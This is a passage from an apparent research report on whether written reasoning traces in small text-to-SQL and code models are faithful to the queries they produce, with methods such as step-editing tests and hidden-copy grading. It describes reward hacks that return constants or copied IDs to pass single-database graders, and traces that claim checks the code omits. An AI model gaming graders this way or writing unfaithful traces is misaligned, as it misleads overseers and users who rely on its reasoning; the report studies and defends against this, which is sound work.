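Traces made almost no difference when the model wrote a single query, but helped by two to three points when it wrote eight queries and a vote over their results picked the answer. Jang and colleagues explain that queries generated directly, without a trace, vary too little for a vote to be useful. Queries varied more usefully when they followed different traces, which is some evidence that the text of a trace affects the query, but this does not show that the meaning of the traces caused the variation.

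The model that wrote traces selectively did so more often as questions got harder, and it matched or beat the others on most measures. On BIRD it averaged 275 tokens per answer, compared with 321 with a trace every time and 64 with none. Jang and colleagues warn that if the model misclassifies a question as simple, the reader has no reasoning to inspect and may find the mistake harder to spot.

After preference training, the version that always wrote traces fell from 84.59% to 69.14% on Spider with a single query, while the version that never wrote them improved slightly. Liu and colleagues, however, had found preference training more reliable with traces on BIRD. The benefit of traces therefore depends on later training as well as on the base model.

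### Training on the wrong reasoning

If a model gains accuracy because its traces contain sound reasoning, training it on unsound traces should remove the gain. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes because a program can check every step of the reasoning, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose.

They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest estimated total path length. Each line of a log records a cell that the algorithm added to its list of candidates or finished exploring. They trained some models on 500,000 mazes with the correct logs, and others on the same mazes and correct paths but with each log taken from a different maze. An equivalent for SQL would pair the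 manager's question and its correct query with a trace about hospital admissions.

A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of mazes of the kind used in training. Adding correct logs to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding logs from the wrong mazes raised it to 83.3%. On a second kind of maze, with randomly placed walls, models trained with correct logs solved 56.2% and those trained with logs from the wrong mazes solved 89.1%. The models trained with logs from the wrong mazes never wrote a valid log, even when they found the right path.

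Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. In a smaller experiment, swapping some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them brought it back up. They speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt, making the right answer more likely even if the text means nothing to a reader.

They also rewarded the models for reaching the goal, using the same GRPO method that *Think2SQL* applied to SQL. For the model trained on correct logs of the second kind of maze, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This decline isn't inevitable, since the logs of another model, trained on the first kind of maze, stayed almost entirely valid under the same reward.

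These models were trained only on mazes, whereas a small SQL model has usually been pre-trained on a lot of text and code before fine-tuning. An additional experiment in *Beyond Semantics* is closer to the SQL case. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, with the logs written as English sentences.

| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct logs | Logs from the wrong mazes |
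|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

They consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, but here the wrong logs were no better than no logs, and much worse in the open caves. Correct logs added 21 points in the mazes with long corridors. The content of the training traces did matter for this pre-trained model, at least on some mazes.

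*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* reports a similar test on question answering, using small pre-trained models. Each trace had two steps, naming the type of question and then picking out the fact that answers it. In the incorrect traces, both steps were wrong but the final answer was right. The three datasets were CoTemp QA (questions about events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries), and bAbI (short reasoning puzzles).

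| Dataset | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

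Training on incorrect traces did better than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in four. In most comparisons, training on either kind of trace improved little or not at all on training with answers alone. The only large gain was for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, and incorrect traces produced about three quarters of that gain. The incorrect traces may also have been less harmful than they sound, because on CoTemp QA the two smallest models trained on wrong facts still picked out the right fact in 56.9% and 73.6% of their own traces.

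Both studies show that a model can sometimes gain accuracy from traces that are wrong or irrelevant, but this doesn't show that a model trained on good traces ignores them. Training on unrelated traces pushes a model to find the answer in the problem itself, since the trace is no help. Training on correct traces doesn't have this effect, so the model may come to rely on them. Two models can therefore reach the same accuracy even if only one of them uses its trace.

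### Changing the reasoning in the prompt

Another way to test the content is to change the text the model sees before answering, without changing the model. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, using 304 BIRD questions and six model configurations. Each question came in three wordings, and each model wrote both SQL and Python for every question.

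In the direct condition, the model wrote only code. In four others, the prompt asked for eight labelled steps first, in plain English, fragments of SQL, fragments of Python or pseudocode. The last three conditions were controls, which put other text in place of the request for plain-English reasoning:

- **Filler:** eight steps about unrelated everyday tasks, of roughly matching length.
- **Scrambled:** the words of an eight-step outline for the question, in random order.
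- **Wrong question:** reasoning written for a different question, about the same database where possible.

Leelar and colleagues compared seven conditions with direct generation across six configurations, three wordings and two languages, for a total of 252 tests. Chance alone would produce about a dozen apparent effects at the usual 5% threshold, so they corrected for the number of tests. After correction, none showed a significant difference, so no style of visible reasoning reliably beat writing the code directly.

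Averaging the six configurations' SQL scores for the original wording of the questions gives:

| Condition | Average SQL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct | 33.4% |
| Plain-English reasoning | 35.1% |
| Filler | 34.6% |
| Scrambled | 35.4% |
| Wrong question | 34.9% |

Every kind of extra text scored slightly above direct generation, and coherent reasoning was not clearly better than the other kinds. With SQL and Python combined, scrambled text scored 0.16 points above coherent reasoning and 1.43 points above direct generation. The 1.43-point difference did remain significant after correction, in a separate set of tests. Leelar and colleagues suggest that words related to the task can affect the code even when they don't form a plan, but they do not conclude that nonsense helps.

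The study could have missed modest effects. One model, GLM-4, rose from 23.68% to 28.29% on SQL with plain-English reasoning, but this gain of 14 questions was not statistically significant after correction. The models also differ from the small SQL models considered here. The open ones have 26 to 32 billion parameters, the maker of the other does not disclose its size, and none were fine-tuned for SQL. Two of the six configurations also had hidden reasoning switched on, so even their "direct" answers may have involved reasoning.

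The controls also changed the prompt rather than a trace the model had written, so a model that received scrambled text could still write sensible steps of its own before the code. Some controls still carried information, since scrambled words can include the right columns, and reasoning for another question about the same shop may include the right tables. Filler, the control with the least information, came within 0.36 points of coherent reasoning when SQL and Python were combined.

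Results from general programming point the other way. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on writing code in 12 languages, with and without a plan written by another model. The plans followed the same template, but some came from GPT-5-mini and others from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 71.9% with no plan, 76.7% with GPT-5-mini's plans and 69.2% with the smaller model's. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap between the two sets of plans was about 4.5 points.

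If any text in the right format were enough, the two sets of plans should have worked about equally well. GPT-5-mini's plans were longer, averaging 380 tokens against 150, but length cannot easily explain why the models did worse with the shorter plans than with no plan. More likely, the models followed the plans to some extent, so the quality of the plans affected the quality of the queries.

This shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can use good reasoning it is given, but producing that reasoning is harder. In a separate test on Python problems, Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to think step by step, and its average accuracy fell from 44.7% to 43.6%. With plans from GPT-5-mini, it reached 49.9%. A small SQL model has to write its own trace, so an experiment that supplies plans from another model may overstate how much the small model's own reasoning can help.

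### What a gain in accuracy says about faithfulness

Suppose one model, Q, trains on queries alone, and another, T, trains on traces and queries. Write $A(\text{T}, \text{trace})$ for T's accuracy when it writes a trace first, and use the same notation for filler or no text at all. The gain that most of the SQL studies measure has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A(\text{T},\text{trace}) - A(\text{Q},\text{none}) ={}& \big[A(\text{T},\text{none}) - A(\text{Q},\text{none})\big] \\
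&+ \big[A(\text{T},\text{filler}) - A(\text{T},\text{none})\big] \\
&+ \big[A(\text{T},\text{trace}) - A(\text{T},\text{filler})\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket is what T gained from training on traces, even when it writes none. For example, it may have become better at recognising which column a question refers to. The second is the effect of any extra text before the query. Only the third depends on the trace's content. Solanki and colleagues' 9.17 points are the sum of all three, plus any effect of the longer training and larger adapter.

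Measuring the brackets separately would be informative but imperfect. A model trained to write traces may do badly without one just because the situation is unfamiliar, as the free-form student did when the prompt asked for a plan. Its accuracy with filler or no text would then be too low, making the trace's content look more important than it is.

Even a large third bracket would not show how the model arrived at any particular query. In Solanki and colleagues' test, the accuracy figures would be the same whether the trace determined all 327 correct queries or only the 55 extra ones, with the model writing the other 272 straight from the question.

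The lack of a gain is just as ambiguous. LLaMA3.1-8B scored 76.01% with and without traces. The traces may have had no effect on its queries, or the model may have followed every step of traces that were no better than its direct attempts. A model that depends entirely on its trace will lose accuracy if the trace is bad, so the drop caused by the weaker plans in Jin and colleagues' experiment is as much a sign of influence as the rise caused by the better ones.

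A gain shows that something about training on traces or writing them improved the queries, which is reason enough to use traces if accuracy is the goal. If the gain is concentrated on questions that take several steps, as it was for Qwen3-8B, it is also somewhat more likely that the queries depend on the traces. Testing this directly still requires editing the traces.

Accuracy is even less informative about disclosure. If a benchmark's reference queries used the finance department's year, that department's solved example would raise the model's score whether or not the traces mentioned it.

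## Whether the written steps and the query agree

Accuracy describes a whole model, but a reader can check whether the trace and the query agree for each output. The reader can see both, so the check requires a way to compare prose with SQL but no reference query or access to the model's internals.

### A procedure for comparing them

The query is the easier half, because a program can parse it, meaning break it into its grammatical parts. Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPER*, divide queries into units such as the selected columns, the tables and their joins, the filters, the grouping, and the ordering with any limit. They use these units to find which part of a wrong query made it fail, but the same division works for comparing a query with its trace:

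1. Read the trace before looking at the query. List the tables, columns, joins, filters, aggregates (counts, sums and averages), grouping, and ordering or limits that it describes. Leave an item blank if the trace doesn't mention it.
2. Parse the query and list the same items. If one query sits inside another, make a separate list for each.
3. Put both lists into the same form. Replace short names such as `o` with the full table name, and treat "in 2025" and a pair of date limits as the same filter.
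4. Mark each item as the same in both, contradictory, only in the trace, or only in the query.
5. Record separately whether the query is right and whether the trace is sound.

The order of the first two steps matters because a reader who has seen the query tends to read the query's meaning into a vague phrase. "Count the customers" could mean `COUNT(o.customer_id)` or `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)`, and it seems to match whichever the reader saw first.

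Some traces already contain most of what the list needs. The training prompt in *VCoT-SQL* (2026) asks the teacher model to go through the selected columns, then the filters, then any grouping, ordering and limits, and finally the tables. Free prose leaves more to interpret and has more gaps. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025), 21 people rated 600 traces that six large models wrote for Python tasks. Incompleteness was the most common problem, at 44.5%, mostly because traces didn't consider unusual cases. Counting every gap as a disagreement would therefore make the real contradictions hard to find. Gaps are still worth recording separately, because an omission about duplicates can change the answer, unlike one about a table's short name.

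### A trace that counts customers and a query that counts orders

The manager's question comes from Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*. They trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model to query retail databases, and when they asked it this question, it counted distinct orders instead of distinct customers. In the four-table shop, the same mistake changes only the first line of the correct query, to `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)`.

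Now pair this query with the constructed trace from the start of the report, which ends by counting the distinct values of `customer_id`. (Rai and colleagues do not report a trace for this query.) The comparison gives:

| Item | Trace | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | `orders`, `order_items`, `products` | `orders`, `order_items`, `products` | Same |
| Joins | On `order_id` and `product_id` | On `order_id` and `product_id` | Same |
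| Filters | Grocery products, orders from 2025 | Grocery products, orders from 2025 | Same |
| Aggregate | Distinct `customer_id` | Distinct `order_id` | Contradictory |
| Grouping, ordering, limit | None | None | Same |

The query counted orders instead of customers. It still returned the right number on the database that Rai and colleagues used for grading, because each of the 10 customers who had bought groceries had placed exactly one order. On a changed copy of the database, two customers had placed five orders between them, so the query returned 15 when the right answer was 12.

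The comparison reveals the mistake without running anything on either database, but it doesn't show whether the trace or the query is wrong. If the manager had asked for the number of orders, the table would show a mismatch in the same row, and the mistake would be in the trace.

### The possible cases

In the table below, a query is right if it gives the correct answer on any data the shop could hold, not just on one grading database. A trace is sound if nothing in it is false and its steps would lead to the answer, even if it leaves some details open. All the examples are constructed for the manager's question.

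| Trace | Query | Do they agree? | What the trace says | What the query does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Yes | Count distinct customers | `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)` |
| Sound | Right | No | Join `customers` and count the distinct customers there | `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)`, without that join |
| Sound | Wrong | Yes | Keep grocery products | `p.category = 'grocery'`, when the stored value is `'Grocery'` |
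| Sound | Wrong | No | Count distinct customers | `COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)` |
| Unsound | Right | Yes | No customer orders twice, so count distinct customers | `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)` |
| Unsound | Right | No | Count the matching rows | `COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)` |
| Unsound | Wrong | Yes | Count the matching rows | `COUNT(*)` |
| Unsound | Wrong | No | Count the matching rows | `COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)` |

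A manager who can't read SQL is worst off when the written steps are correct but the query contradicts them, because the mistake appears only in the query. When the steps and the query share a mistake, as with "count the matching rows" and `COUNT(*)`, a careful reader of the steps has a chance to notice it.

A sound trace can also agree with a wrong query. The step "keep grocery products" doesn't specify the exact spelling, and in a case-sensitive database the query finds no products because its capitalization doesn't match. The trace and the query can therefore agree only on the parts of the query that the trace describes.

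The claim that no customer orders twice is a different kind of flaw, a false reason for a correct operation. The procedure lists only operations, so it shows no difference between the trace and the query. Someone still has to check the trace's reasons against the facts.

### Wrong queries with the right result

Execution accuracy makes the distinctions in this table less clear, because it counts a query as right whenever the results match on one database. In the main example, a grader would record a sound trace and a right query. If the trace had instead said "count the orders", the grader would have seen a mistaken plan followed by a correct answer, and anyone who inferred good reasoning from correct answers would have approved the plan.

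These lucky matches are common enough to matter. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. It turns both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver, a program that finds values to satisfy such constraints, to look for that database. If the solver finds one, the queries are definitely different. If it doesn't, they match on every database up to the size searched, but might differ on a larger one.

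When this test replaced BIRD's official one, the reported accuracy of ten text-to-SQL systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. One question asked how many male patients met certain conditions. One query counted examinations and the other counted distinct patients, and both returned 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings of that question reasonable. They also found that the reference query was often the wrong one, so the fall in accuracy isn't due only to wrong queries that had passed by chance. The same tool could compare a query with its trace if someone first wrote the trace's plan as SQL.

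Other work has found the same weakness. *SynSQL* (2026) required queries to match on several databases and measured a relative drop of 6 to 9% on BIRD. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that passed without a required `DISTINCT` because the test data contained no duplicates.

### Grading on hidden copies

Rai and colleagues tried to close this gap in the reward that trains a model. Let $D_0$ be the original database and $D_1$ to $D_K$ copies that the model never sees. Write $C_k = 1$ if the model's query and the reference query return the same result on $D_k$, and $C_k = 0$ otherwise. The usual reward and the strict alternative are

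$$R_{\text{single}} = C_0, \qquad R_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k$$

One mismatch on any copy makes the whole product zero. There were usually two copies, each with one kind of edit. One kind changes the right answer, for example by adding customers, which exposes a query that returns a memorised number. The other keeps the right answer but adds rows that would make a mistaken query return the wrong one, such as a second order from an existing customer. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) calls a database of this second kind "discriminating" because it preserves the facts the question asks about but changes the number of related rows, so a wrong query that used to give the same result as the right one no longer does.

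Before any training, Rai and colleagues tested the two rewards on fixed sets of queries for 1,302 questions. The sets included buggy queries, which were realistic variants of the reference queries, and hacks, which returned the answer as a constant, returned nothing, or selected rows by identification numbers copied from the original database.

| Type of query | Number tested | Full reward from one database | Full reward with hidden copies |
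|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic buggy queries | 1,814 | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Constructed hacks | 2,839 | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Correct queries | 2,847 | 100% | 100% |

Testing on the single database rewarded every hack that used a constant or copied identification numbers. Testing on the hidden copies caught all the hacks that used constants and most of those that copied identification numbers, without rejecting any correct query. It was less effective against ordinary mistakes, because a randomly chosen copy may not change the rows that a bug depends on. For queries that count orders instead of customers, the share with full reward fell from 24.6% to 10.4%.

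How results are compared also matters. When the comparison ignored repeated rows, as BIRD's does, 37.5% of the buggy queries earned a reward on the original database, including all 203 that left out a needed `DISTINCT`.

A buggy query is less likely to pass by accident on a larger database. With 50 customers, 29.2% of buggy queries passed on the original data, but with 500 customers only 0.8% did. Real questions often concern one city or one product category, though, so their queries read only a small part of a large database and can still pass by accident. A larger database also doesn't help detect a memorised constant, which is right on the database it came from, whatever its size.

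The better reward did not produce a better model on the retail questions. In the main comparison, Rai and colleagues used a less strict version, which required a match on the original database and then set the reward by the share of copies matched. They trained three pairs of models with GRPO, changing only the reward within each pair. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched on the original database and four new copies.

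| Training | Correct answers on retail questions |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.4% |
| Single-database reward, three runs | 11.7% |
| Hidden-copy reward, three runs | 8.4% |

The strict reward brought no gain either. In a pair of models trained on hard questions, the one trained with the strict reward scored 6.3%, and the one trained with the single-database reward scored 7.1%. These results don't establish that hidden copies do harm, because the gap between paired models ranged from 7.2 points in favour of the single database to 1.2 points against it. Rai and colleagues suggest that the two rewards were too alike in practice, since they disagreed on only 5 to 7% of the model's attempts. On Spider, which none of the models had trained on in this experiment, the hidden-copy models scored 1.6 points higher, but this difference is also within the variation between runs.

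### From a right answer to a sound trace

A correct result doesn't guarantee that the model's written reasoning is sound, because a wrong query can return the right result and a correct query can follow unsound reasoning.

The first gap is wider for weaker models, so a right result from a weaker model is weaker evidence that the query is right. Suppose a model writes 60 right queries and 40 wrong ones, and 29.5% of the wrong ones pass on the grading database, the same share as for Rai and colleagues' buggy queries. About 12 wrong queries then pass along with the 60 right ones, so one passing query in six is wrong. If the model writes only 20 right queries, about 24 of the 80 wrong ones pass, and more than half of the passing queries are wrong.

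Real models differ in the same direction. On Spider, 18 to 28% of the passing queries from Rai and colleagues' small models failed on at least one additional database, compared with 8 to 15% for eight published systems. Some of those failures come from ties or ambiguous references, so the true shares of wrong queries are lower.

For the gap between a right query and a sound trace, the evidence comes from other programming tasks. In *Are They All Good?* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined 1,023 programs that three large reasoning models wrote for real software projects, together with their traces. Their counts give this table:

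| | Program passed its tests | Program failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 185 | 56 | 241 |
| Faulty trace | 25 | 757 | 782 |
| Total | 210 | 813 | 1,023 |

The paper reports that 11.9% of correct programs (25 of 210) had a faulty trace. This figure is useful to someone who has a working program and wonders whether the reasoning is sound. The paper also reports that 18.5% of correct traces came with a wrong program, which is useful to someone who has checked the reasoning and wonders about the program. The two percentages can't be added or compared because they are shares of different totals. The 18.5% also doesn't match the paper's counts, which give 56 of 241, or 23%.

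Both figures depend on how people judged the traces. For the failed programs, the annotators had the error messages and a reference solution, and a reader who knows that a program failed is more likely to find fault with its plan. DeepSeek-R1's results on one of the two benchmarks are suspiciously neat, with correct traces for all 70 passing programs and faulty traces for all 160 failing ones.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) found a far larger share in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers to mathematics, science and general knowledge questions came with flawed reasoning. Three language models scored every step from 0 to 1, and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8, so a few partly wrong steps were enough. This range and the 11.9% come from different tasks, models, judges and standards, and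 neither is a good estimate of the rate for SQL.

### Separating agreement from soundness

None of these percentages measures agreement directly. A program can fail after a correct trace because it departs from the trace, or because the trace left out a detail that the program then got wrong. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the reasoning was right separately from whether the program followed it. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 44,000 solutions to competitive programming problems, each with its reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini sorted them into three groups. In the first, the reasoning was flawless and the program followed it. In the second, the reasoning was flawed and the program still followed it. In the third, the program and the reasoning were inconsistent.

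They dropped the inconsistent group from their analysis, which left 33,146 solutions. Subtraction puts the dropped group at 10,854, or about a quarter of the total. The remaining solutions divide as follows:

| Reasoning, followed by the program | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27.2% |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23.3% |

Programs that followed flawless reasoning passed only four percentage points more often than those that followed flawed reasoning. Of the programs that passed, 62% had followed reasoning that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, called flawed. The judge's labels are also hard to reconcile with the 73% failure rate among programs that followed flawless reasoning, because a complete and correct plan, faithfully carried out, should produce a working program. Many of these plans presumably left out important details or had flaws that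 GPT-4o-mini missed. In a check of 100 solutions, its labels matched those of two human readers 91% of the time.

Fan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra reward for good reasoning, which it received only when its program passed all the tests. Average accuracy over several programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training with only a reward for passing tests, and 58.5% with the extra reward. This addresses a problem from the earlier GRPO example, where a correct query earned the same advantage whether the plan in its trace was to count customers or rows. But the model that scores the reasoning is given only the problem and the trace, not the program. A sound trace followed by a program that works in a different way would still earn the full reward, so the training does not directly encourage agreement between the two.

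*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for small models. Four code models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote C++ functions from public requirements documents, giving a few steps of reasoning before each function. A program looked for reasoning that mentioned a check, such as testing for empty input, and then searched the function for any code that performs a check.

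| Prompt | Functions whose reasoning mentions a check | Of these, no check found | Check found when the reasoning mentions none |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 966 | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| Asks for secure code | 1,372 | 50.1% | 16.7% |

In one example, a function was supposed to validate a web page's HTML. The reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, but the code contained only comments and the line `return true`. A comparable SQL case would be a trace that includes a step to remove cancelled orders, followed by a query without that filter.

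The reasoning was still informative, since with the prompt for secure code, functions were three times as likely to contain a check if the reasoning mentioned one. The search is also crude, because it counts any check it recognises, even if the reasoning described a different one, and misses checks written in an unusual way. Mahmud and colleagues did not verify this measure by hand, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher or lower. The same kind of search should work better on SQL, where it is easy to detect whether a query contains `DISTINCT`.

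### Why disagreement is possible

A model generates its query one token at a time, and each token depends on the question, the schema, the trace and the query so far. The trace can make some tokens more likely, but it can't rule any out, so the query doesn't have to follow the trace.

Suppose the trace includes a step to count distinct customers, and the model has written the query as far as `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.`. It might give `customer_id` a probability of 90% and `order_id` 10%. If it picks tokens at random in these proportions, one query in ten will contradict its trace. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness, but that token may be `order_id` if the queries in the model's training data mostly counted orders. A program that checks the grammar and the column names wouldn't catch the mismatch, because both versions are valid SQL.

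Other designs are built so that the query follows the plan. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, a model only selects a structured plan, and ordinary software turns that plan into SQL. Unless the software has a fault, the query matches the plan, though the plan can still be wrong. When a small model writes its trace and query as one continuous text, nothing guarantees that the two agree. The usual training does little to make them agree, because neither the imitation loss nor a reward for results compares them.

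### Why agreement does not prove dependence

If a step in the trace is to count customers but the query counts orders, the model did not get that part of the query by following that step. Agreement is weaker evidence about whether the model followed the trace, because it can take "distinct customers", "grocery" and "2025" from the manager's question separately for the trace and the query.

A trace and a query can agree quite often even when they are produced independently. Suppose a model's traces describe counting customers 80% of the time and counting orders the other 20%, and its queries count each in the same proportions, independently of the trace. Both will count customers in 64% of attempts and orders in another 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time. The trace would look like a moderately reliable explanation of the query even though it had no influence on it.

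One way to allow for this is to compare each query with the traces from other attempts at the same question. If queries match those traces as often as their own, the agreement comes from the question. If they match their own traces more often, something in the trace must affect the query, because all the attempts start from the same prompt and differ only in what the model has written since. The comparison wouldn't show which part of the trace was responsible. An early remark that customers may order several times could lead to both the final step and the query, with the final step having no effect on the query. The comparison also can't separate the two explanations when every attempt plans to count customers and every query does so.

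## Whether the query depends on what the steps say

To find out whether a particular step affects the query, a tester has to change that step and see what the model writes next.

### Editing one step

Here is the test on the manager's question about grocery customers:

1. Let the model write its trace, and stop it before the query.
2. Change one detail in one step. For example, "the category is 'Grocery'" becomes "the category is 'Bakery'". Leave the question and the schema alone.
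3. Delete everything after the edited step, since a later step may repeat the original detail.
4. Let the model write the rest of the trace and the query.
5. Look at the filter in the new query.

| Filter in the new query | Rest of the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `p.category = 'Bakery'` | Carries on from the edit | Follows the edit |
| `p.category = 'Grocery'` | Never mentions the change | Ignores the edit |
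| `p.category = 'Grocery'` | Points out that the question asks about groceries | Corrects the edit |
| Something else, or no working query | Anything | Loses the thread |

The follows-edit rate is the share of tests in which the query takes up the change. If $\hat{s}_n$ is the query written after the edit to question $n$, then over $N$ questions

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\hat{s}_n \text{ contains the edited detail})$$

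The test needs a control in which the trace is cut at the same place and the model continues from the unedited step. Few models will write 'Bakery' without the edit, so the control hardly matters for that edit. It matters more if the edit turns "count distinct customers" into "count the matching rows", because some queries count rows anyway. If 60 of 200 queries count rows after the edit and 24 of 200 do so without it, the edit accounts for 18 percentage points rather than 30. The control also shows how often the model can finish a sensible query from that point.

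Suppose a tester makes the category edit, or one like it, on 200 different questions, and 170 queries follow it. The rate is 85%, but another 200 questions would give a slightly different figure. A standard 95% interval for a proportion $\hat{p}$, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

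which gives roughly 79% to 89%. With 17 out of 20 the rate would again be 85%, but the interval would run from 64% to 95%. The calculation treats the questions as independent, so running the manager's question 200 times would say a lot about that question and little about the model.

The follows-edit rate misses influence that is too weak to change the query. A finer measure is the drop in the log-probability of the original query $s$ when the edited trace $r^*$ replaces the original trace $r$:

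$$D = \log P(s \mid q,d,r) - \log P(s \mid q,d,r^*)$$

Suppose the model gives `'Grocery'` a probability of 0.98 after the original trace and 0.70 after the edited one, and the rest of the query is equally likely under both. The model will usually still write `'Grocery'` after the edit, but $D$ is $\ln(0.98/0.70)$, or about 0.34, so the step had some influence. If the probability falls to 0.05 instead, $D$ is about 3. Almost any change to the trace can lower the probability a little, so the drop should be compared with the drop from a harmless rewording of the same step.

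Both measures can miss dependence on the steps, because the edited step contradicts the question, which still asks about groceries. If the query keeps `'Grocery'`, the question outweighed the edited step. The original step may still have had an effect, because it agreed with the question and either alone might have been enough. Following the edit is therefore good evidence of dependence, but failing to follow it is weaker evidence of independence. One way to avoid this problem is to edit something the question leaves open, such as changing "2025 means the calendar year" to "2025 means the year starting on 1 July 2025".

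### Early findings about model size

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, then had the first model continue from there. They also cut traces short and asked the model for an answer straight away.

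How much the model's answer depended on the trace varied widely between tasks. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. These differences had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. Traces improved accuracy by only about one point on a set of logic questions, yet the model depended on them more there than on any other task except algebra.

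Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a trace, a measure that takes less computation. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that larger and more capable models often depend less on what they write.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models and found the measure misleading. Some small models gave the same answer with and without a trace because they favoured a particular option letter. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the score by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared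 with 2.5% before the correction.

How often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace unavoidably depends partly on its accuracy. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly in each condition must give the same answer on at least 80% of them, whatever effect the trace has. Similarly, a good text-to-SQL model would often write equivalent queries with and without a trace. Editing a step avoids this problem because the model writes a trace in both conditions, but the result can still depend on the model's ability.

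### A task where every step has a known answer

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open models on a puzzle simple enough for a program to check every step. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to work out where the letters end up after between 2 and 24 swaps. It writes down the contents of all four boxes after each swap. Xin replaced the contents at one step with a different, wrong arrangement and let the model continue:

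| Step | Correct contents | Contents if the model follows the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | D A C B (edited) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B A D C | D A B C |

If the model answers D A B C, it worked from the edited line, and if it answers B A D C, it went back to the correct contents.

These results are for Qwen3, a family of open models, in the versions its makers trained further to act as assistants. Each model attempted 1,800 problems. Step accuracy is the share of unedited traces that were correct up to the point of the edit.

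| Size | Step accuracy | Follows the edit | Returns to the correct contents | Another wrong answer | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 1.7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 4B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 8B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The follows-edit rate rises with size, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found. It also rose with size in two other model families. Google's Gemma 3 went from 0.27 at 1 billion parameters to 0.98 at 12 billion, and Meta's Llama 3 went from 0.07 at 1 billion to 0.73 at 8 billion.

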